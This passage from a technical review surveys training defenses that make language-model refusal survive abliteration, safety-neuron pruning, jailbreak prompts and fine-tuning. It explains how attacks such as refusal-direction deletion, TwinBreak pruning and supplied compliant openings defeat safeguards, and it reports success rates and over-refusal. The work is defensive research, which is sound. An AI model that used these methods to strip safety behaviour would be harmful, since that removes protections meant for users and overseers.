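- *metatags*, which label text as harmful or safe
- dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request

The researchers deleted one direction from each model's activations as it responded to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. GPT-5 judged which replies were refusals. Its labels correlated at about 0.98 with human labels on a sample of 10 prompts.

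| Training data | Effect of the deletion on refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Clear loss |
| Safe text only | Clear loss |
| Safe text and rewritten text | Large loss, from the highest starting level |
| Safe text, rewritten text and metatags | Small loss |
| Safe text, rewritten text and refusal dialogues | Smaller loss than without the dialogues |
| All four ingredients | Smallest loss |

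Filtering and rewriting therefore didn't protect refusal by themselves, but adding metatags or refusal dialogues did, and the combination worked best. Each model was tested on only 50 harmful prompts, so each refusal rate has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, and the ranking of the more robust versions is uncertain.

Agnihotri and colleagues also state that training on refusals alone is among the easiest kinds of training to defeat, but none of their models were trained that way. They used refusal dialogues only in addition to filtered and rewritten text, and adding the dialogues made refusal more robust. The study therefore doesn't directly support the idea that a narrow refusal style makes a model fragile.

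The researchers suggest that combining ingredients spreads safety over more of the activation space, but neither they nor Abu Shairah and colleagues measured dimension. Metatags might instead have strengthened the model's recognition of harm, which could protect refusal without adding directions.

There is also some doubt about which direction the attack deleted. The paper says the researchers subtracted each group's average from its activations, combined the harmful and harmless groups, and took the first principal component. Like full centering, this removes the usual refusal direction from the data. But the paper also says it follows a public recipe that uses the difference in means, so the code may not match this description. If the code does match, a model might have kept its refusals because the attack missed its refusal direction. That could apply to Qwen3-14B, which lost no refusals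 in this study, although it also resisted Winninger's deletions.

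## Training that disables part of the safety mechanism

Varied refusal openings, extended refusals and LoX all leave the model's existing safety mechanism intact during training. Other methods disable part of it and train the model to refuse anyway. Switching the disabled part back on afterwards should leave the model with a backup, as in the OR gate. If $m$ is the disabled part, which may change from step to step, the training loss for a harmful prompt $x$ with refusal $y$ is

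$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_m\left[-\log p(y \mid x,\ m \text{ disabled})\right]$$

A model can lower this loss without using new directions. More components could write to the old refusal direction, which raises component spread but not dimension. The refusal signal could also grow stronger, which can protect a model even against deletion. In the earlier model with a threshold of 5 and strengths of 8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, deleting the strongest direction left a total of 2 and stopped refusal. If training triples every strength, the same deletion leaves 6 and the model still refuses, although its stable rank hasn't changed.

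Surviving ablation therefore doesn't prove that dimension rose. Tripling the strengths also raises a harmless prompt's total from 2 to 6, so the model now refuses it. A rise in over-refusal suggests that refusal grew stronger, though training on harmless look-alikes can hide it.

### Attention-head dropout

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, applied the idea to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They scored each attention head $h$ by how much it writes along the refusal direction $r$, computed as $|r^{\mathsf T}o_h|$, where $o_h$ is the vector the head adds to the residual stream at the last token. For each of 50 harmful prompts, they switched off the heads with the highest scores. Switching off even a moderate number made harmful replies much more common. For example, with 50 of its 1,024 heads switched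 off, Llama-3 8B answered a request it had previously refused.

Their training method switches off heads at random:

1. Give each head a multiplier $m_h$, which is 0 with probability $\beta$ and $1/(1-\beta)$ otherwise.
2. Multiply each head's output by its $m_h$.
3. Adjust the weights to make the desired reply more likely, then draw new multipliers.

Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for 256 harmful requests and to 0 for ordinary instructions. The models themselves wrote the training replies.

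A short calculation shows why this spreads refusal over more heads. Let $c_h$ be head $h$'s contribution along $r$, and let $C$ be the total. Under dropout the total still averages $C$, but its variance is

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\sum_h c_h^2$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a single head that carries the whole signal produces either 0 or $2C$, so refusal fails half the time however large $C$ is. If 100 heads carry equal shares, the standard deviation of the total signal falls to $C/10$ and refusal rarely fails. But every head's contribution in this calculation lies along $r$, so the signal can be spread across many heads while refusal stays one-dimensional.

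After training, harmful replies increased much more slowly as Huang and colleagues removed heads. The models also resisted jailbreak prompts. The table gives harmful replies before and after training for three automated attacks, as labeled by Llama Guard 3, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the models refused:

| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive | Over-refusal |
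|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% | 14.5% → 13.3% |

Over-refusal hardly changed, so a general increase in refusing can't explain the results. However, the comparison is with the original models, so it combines the effects of dropout and extra safety training. Training the same models on the same data without dropout would separate the two.

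A model could also pass the head-removal test without having a real backup. Training removed heads only on harmful requests, so the model could have learned to treat missing heads as a reason to refuse. Removing heads while the model responds to harmless requests would show whether this happened. The over-refusal rates don't show this, because they were measured with all heads active.

The evidence therefore supports greater component spread, with some doubt. It says little about dimension, since the tests removed heads and not directions.

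### Addition by Subtraction

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, disable neurons instead of heads, and choose them deliberately. An MLP first expands an activation into thousands of intermediate values, its neurons, and then combines them into an update for the residual stream. To find the neurons that matter for safety, the method uses an existing attack called TwinBreak. This compares $n$ pairs of prompts that are nearly identical except that one is harmful. If $a_j$ is the value of neuron $j$, its score is

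$$T_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_j(\text{harmless}_i) - a_j(\text{harmful}_i)\right|$$

TwinBreak sets the top 1% of neurons in each layer to zero, recomputes the scores and repeats, usually for five rounds. As an attack it stops there, with a model that no longer refuses. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko use the resulting list for training:

1. Freeze the weights of all the listed neurons, so that training cannot change them.
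2. Switch off the highest-scoring group.
3. Train the rest of the model by direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and harmful replies.
4. After a set number of steps, switch off the next group as well, and continue until the whole list is off.
5. Switch all the neurons back on.

Removing neurons gradually keeps the model partly safe while it learns, whereas removing them all at once would leave it with little safety to build on and damage its other abilities. The training data consisted of 1,000 preference pairs, 850 ordinary instructions and 150 harmless XSTest prompts. Harmless prompts also passed through the pruned model, so missing neurons were not a reliable sign of a harmful request.

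#### Results on four models

The researchers tested the trained models with TwinBreak, with a second neuron-pruning attack called NeuroStrike, and with ablation of a single refusal direction. These three columns use the StrongREJECT score. The jailbreak column averages ten ways of rewording requests, such as role-play and appeals to authority. Each cell gives the result before and after training:

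| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Direction ablation | Jailbreak prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

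The fall from 0.75 to 0.05 in Llama-3 8B is the result most relevant to dimensionality, because the training disabled neurons without intervening on any direction. If new neurons had only written to the old refusal direction, deleting that direction should have worked as well as before.

Over-refusal stayed low, but the test used only 100 harmless XSTest prompts, and the models had trained on the benchmark's other 150, so the result may underestimate over-refusal on other prompts. General abilities changed little, with MMLU scores shifting by between −3.2 and +0.7 points.

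#### How much the pruning contributed

Controls on Gemma-2 2B show that the benefit depends on which neurons are pruned. Without pruning, the same preference training lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52. Pruning random neurons gave 0.50, and pruning the whole list from the start gave 0.38. The full method reached 0.23, so preference training alone accounts for about 40% of the improvement.

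These controls used only TwinBreak, the same attack used to select the neurons, so we can't tell from them how much pruning contributed to the resistance against direction ablation. Preference training alone might explain much of it.

#### Attackers who prune more

An attacker who knows about the defense can prune more neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let TwinBreak run for up to 15 rounds instead of five:

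| Model | Undefended, 5 rounds | Defended, 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The score more than doubled in Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 4B but remained far below the undefended level. In Qwen3 it was still rising at 15 rounds. The attacker adapts here only by using the same method for longer. An attacker could also prune neurons and delete directions together.

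Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe the result as "denser" safety alignment, but they did not measure density directly or count directions. The most likely change is that safety alignment became more spread out across the model's components. The ablation results suggest that refusal also depends on directions other than the deleted one, though these may have existed before the training and grown stronger.

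### Deleting the refusal direction during training

If the concern is that an attacker will delete the refusal direction, the obvious exercise is to delete it during training.

#### ReFAT

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues developed an early version, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024). They found that four kinds of jailbreak prompt all shift activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful prompts, the jailbreaks almost stopped working. Deleting the direction could therefore imitate many attacks with little computation.

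At every layer, ReFAT computes a direction, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 harmful prompts and on 32 harmless ones. While the model learns to refuse, ReFAT deletes each layer's direction on some of the harmful training prompts and leaves the harmless prompts unchanged. It recomputes the directions every four steps, so if training moves refusal to a new direction, that direction is soon deleted too.

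The table compares attack success rates under direction ablation, averaged over three automatic judges. Refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but omits the deletion. R2D2 trains on jailbreak prompts that it keeps updating. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the token embeddings, and latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the network.

| Training | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
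|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 43.9% | 44.6% | n/a |
| Continuous adversarial training | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | n/a | n/a |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

ReFAT reduced the rate far more than the other methods did, with little increase in over-refusal. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered went from 97.2% to 97.6% for Llama-3, from 92.4% to 88.4% for Mistral and from 89.2% to 88.7% for Gemma. Refusal training alone lowered Mistral's share by the same amount.

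Like attention-head dropout, ReFAT disables the mechanism only on harmful prompts, so a model might learn to refuse whenever the component along $r$ is missing. This is less of a concern with the test attack, which sets the component to its average on harmless prompts and so leaves no obvious gap for the model to detect.

Some suffix attacks still worked, often by making the model reply in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the directions from more varied prompts. They did not count directions before and after training.

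#### DeepRefusal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which finds the single best refusal direction before training, keeps it fixed, and deletes it at random during training. Each layer is eligible with probability $p$, and within an eligible layer each token position loses the direction with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, a given activation therefore loses it a quarter of the time. The method also starts some training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

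Because the deletion misses many layers, a later layer could simply write the direction back. That would be enough to satisfy the training but would not survive an attack that deletes the direction everywhere. To see what the models actually learned, Xie and colleagues attacked them with the original model's direction and also with a new one computed from the trained model. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3 8B, with over-refusal measured on prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench:

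| Deletion probability $p$ | Original direction deleted | New direction deleted | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At $p = 0.3$, deleting the original direction rarely suppressed refusal, but deleting a new one worked nearly as well as the attack did on the undefended model. Refusal seems to have moved to another direction rather than spread across more of them. Testing only the original direction would therefore have made the model look robust.

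At $p = 0.5$ and above, deleting a new direction fails too. This sudden improvement is hard to explain by refusal using several directions, because nothing in the training discourages the model from relying on one new direction. Over-refusal also rises, from 23.5% at $p = 0.3$ to 49.5% at $p = 1$, which fits a general strengthening of refusal.

The main comparison covered four models. With $p = 0.5$, deleting the new direction succeeded 0.2% of the time in Llama-3 8B and 0.0% in Gemma 7B, down from 92.5% and 78.9%. (The higher figure of 3.3% for Llama-3 comes from the separate test of $p$.) In Llama-2 7B, deleting the original direction never worked, but deleting the new one still worked 36.9% of the time, so refusal had at least partly moved in that model too.

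Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found more over-refusal when they tested DeepRefusal themselves. Their DeepRefusal version of Llama-3 8B refused 48% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 5% for the original model and 1% after Addition by Subtraction. Xie and colleagues had included examples in the training data to limit over-refusal.

#### A disagreement about moving targets

Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal does not recompute its directions during training. Xie and colleagues tried recomputing them, following Yu and colleagues' approach, and found the directions unstable. An attack that deleted a new direction from the trained model then succeeded 75.8% of the time. Using a different fixed direction for each layer was no better, and the attack succeeded 77.4% of the time.

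The test attacks may explain why recomputing worked for ReFAT. Yu and colleagues trained and attacked with a separate direction for each layer, while Xie and colleagues' main method trained and attacked with one direction for the whole network. In both studies, the successful method was tested against the same kind of deletion used in its training. Testing each method against the other study's attack would show how much of the protection is general. The studies also used different data and judges, so their percentages are hard to compare directly.

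### Adversarial training and measured dimension

None of these results includes a count of directions before and after training. Two studies of more general adversarial training measure something close to dimension, and neither found that robustness came from higher dimension.

#### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training doesn't choose a refusal direction in advance. At each step it looks for the small change $\delta$ to the activations that does the most harm, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it:

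$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,\ x + \delta)$$

In the quadratic model, this should reduce the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. One way to reduce it is to spread the same total sensitivity over more directions. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, likewise expected the method to spread refusal over more directions.

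They compared three versions of Llama-2 7B: the original chat model, one with adversarial training on the embeddings, and one with latent adversarial training at the fourth layer. They paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones, subtracted the activations within each pair, and took the singular value decomposition of the differences. Then they deleted each model's own refusal direction and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. The stable ranks below are the reciprocals of the first component's share:

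| Training | First component | Second component | Stable rank | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbations | 43.76% | 4.79% | 2.3 | 38.08% |
| Original chat model | 49.43% | 4.76% | 2.0 | 20.38% |
| Latent perturbations | about 54% | about 20% | 1.9 | 16.92% |

The more concentrated a model's differences were, the fewer refusals it kept, as the dimension hypothesis predicts. But there are only three models, and the 95% confidence intervals for the bottom two overlap (16.9% to 23.9% and 13.7% to 20.1%). Only the model trained on embedding perturbations clearly differs from the others.

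The ranking by dimension also depends on which components are counted. Each harmful prompt was paired with an unrelated harmless one, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, so much of the variance beyond the first two components may reflect subject matter. If only the first two components concern refusal, the stable ranks become 1.11, 1.10 and 1.37, in the order of the table. Latent adversarial training would then have produced the highest dimension and the weakest resistance, the opposite of the prediction.

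This ambiguity may be why summaries of the study differ. The LessWrong post *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal* describes refusal as more distributed after latent adversarial training, while the paper calls it more concentrated. The second component's share of the variance grew from about 5% to 20%, but the first two components together account for far more of the variance than before.

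A direction taken from the latent-trained model was the most effective against all three versions. Abbas and colleagues think the training gave refusal a cleaner representation, which a single vector can approximate better. If so, a defense can help an attacker estimate the refusal direction more accurately.

#### Refusal that moves to an earlier layer

Young cites a study of R2D2 as evidence that adversarial training can move refusal without giving it more dimensions. In that study, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B. They tested the model at several points with a fixed set of attacks and, at three of those points, with new attacks optimized against the current version:

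| Training step | Fixed attacks succeed | New attacks succeed | Over-refusal | Layer of best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | n/a | 100% | 24 |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23 |
| 100 | 0% | n/a | 100% | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 0 |

Early in training, the model blocked every attack because it refused everything, including all the harmless XSTest prompts. As it became useful again, the attacks began to succeed again. The early robustness therefore clearly came from stronger refusal.

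Over the same period, the best direction for controlling refusal moved from layer 24 to layer 0, while the effective rank stayed at about 1.24. Lan and colleagues conclude that the training reorganized refusal without expanding it. The same shift happened sooner under ordinary fine-tuning, which left the model much less robust. Moving to an early layer therefore doesn't protect the model by itself.

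The rank measurement is weaker evidence than it appears. Lan and colleagues computed one difference in means for each candidate layer and token position and stacked these in a matrix. The matrix's effective rank measures how much the average direction varies across the network, not how much the refusal shift varies across prompts. Refusal could spread out by using different mixtures of directions for different prompts. The effective rank would not detect this, though the measure Labunets used would.

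The researchers chose the "best" direction only from those whose deletion did not change the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. The layers near 24 may still have separated harmful from harmless prompts at step 500, but deleting their directions had become too disruptive, which is close to what a defender wants.

Deleting the layer-0 direction didn't remove refusal. At step 500, it cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25% to 0.3%. Deleting the three leading directions at that layer cut that rate to zero but raised over-refusal from 22.8% to 96.8%, so these directions may have helped the model recognize harmless requests.

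### Defenses against attacks they weren't built for

An attacker can choose a method that the defender didn't train against. The table combines results for Llama-3 8B from Xie and colleagues (first three columns, attack success rates) and from Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (last two columns, StrongREJECT scores). Circuit breakers are a defense that diverts activations when they begin to lead toward harmful text. A "supplied opening" means the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply.

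| Defense | Own direction deleted | Original direction deleted | Supplied opening | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 92.5% | 86.8% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 77.7% | 76.6% | 3.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Circuit breakers | 1.2% | 48.0% | 0.6% | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
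| Addition by Subtraction | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Training a model to recover from harmful openings protects it against attacks that use such openings but barely helps against deletion. Latent adversarial training also barely helps against deletion, which agrees with the small effect that Yu and colleagues measured.

Testing circuit breakers with only one attack can be misleading. Deleting a direction computed from the protected model almost never worked, but deleting the original model's direction worked 48% of the time. The defense had apparently made the direction harder to find, but the model still depended on it. The pattern was reversed for Llama-2 7B, where deleting the protected model's direction worked 66.0% of the time and deleting the original model's direction worked 7.9% of the time. Circuit breakers also withstood one neuron-pruning attack but failed against the other.

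DeepRefusal and Addition by Subtraction transferred best to attacks they were not trained against. DeepRefusal trained against deleted directions and also resisted neuron pruning. Deleting a direction was likewise less effective against Addition by Subtraction, which trained against pruned neurons. This suggests that disabling part of the mechanism during training can build a backup that works somewhat beyond the attack used in training. However, DeepRefusal also has a high over-refusal rate, so its robustness may come from stronger refusal overall.

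Even DeepRefusal gave Mistral 7B little protection against prompts that disguise a harmful request as a coding task. These prompts succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% with ordinary refusal training.

#### Fine-tuning

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude fine-tuning attacks from their study, and so do Xie and colleagues. This omission is important because anyone who can prune neurons or edit a model's weights can usually fine-tune it too. A backup adds to the refusal signal, so fine-tuning could take longer to overcome it. But Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can outweigh the signal without removing it, and an attacker who controls the training can continue until that happens.

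Defenses against fine-tuning don't protect against abliteration either. Young reports a test by Kuo, Smith and Yadav of several such defenses on Llama-3.1 8B. Their attack deleted a direction at a single layer and kept the best of 96 attempts. It succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on the defended models, compared with 99% on the undefended one. A likely reason is that these defenses make it harder for gradient descent to reach a compliant model, whereas abliteration calculates its edit directly.

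Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, argue that such defenses fail even against the kinds of attack they were designed to stop once attackers adapt to them.

#### Misleading the attacker's estimate

A defense can also target the calculation that finds the refusal direction. Young describes work by Muhamed, Diab and Smith, who add decoy directions that corrupt the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. This reduced the success of an automated abliteration tool on Llama-3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Refusal in such a model might still depend on a single direction that the usual estimate misses. Young warns that defenses targeting this estimate may not help against methods that don't use one, such as the rank-50 edit.
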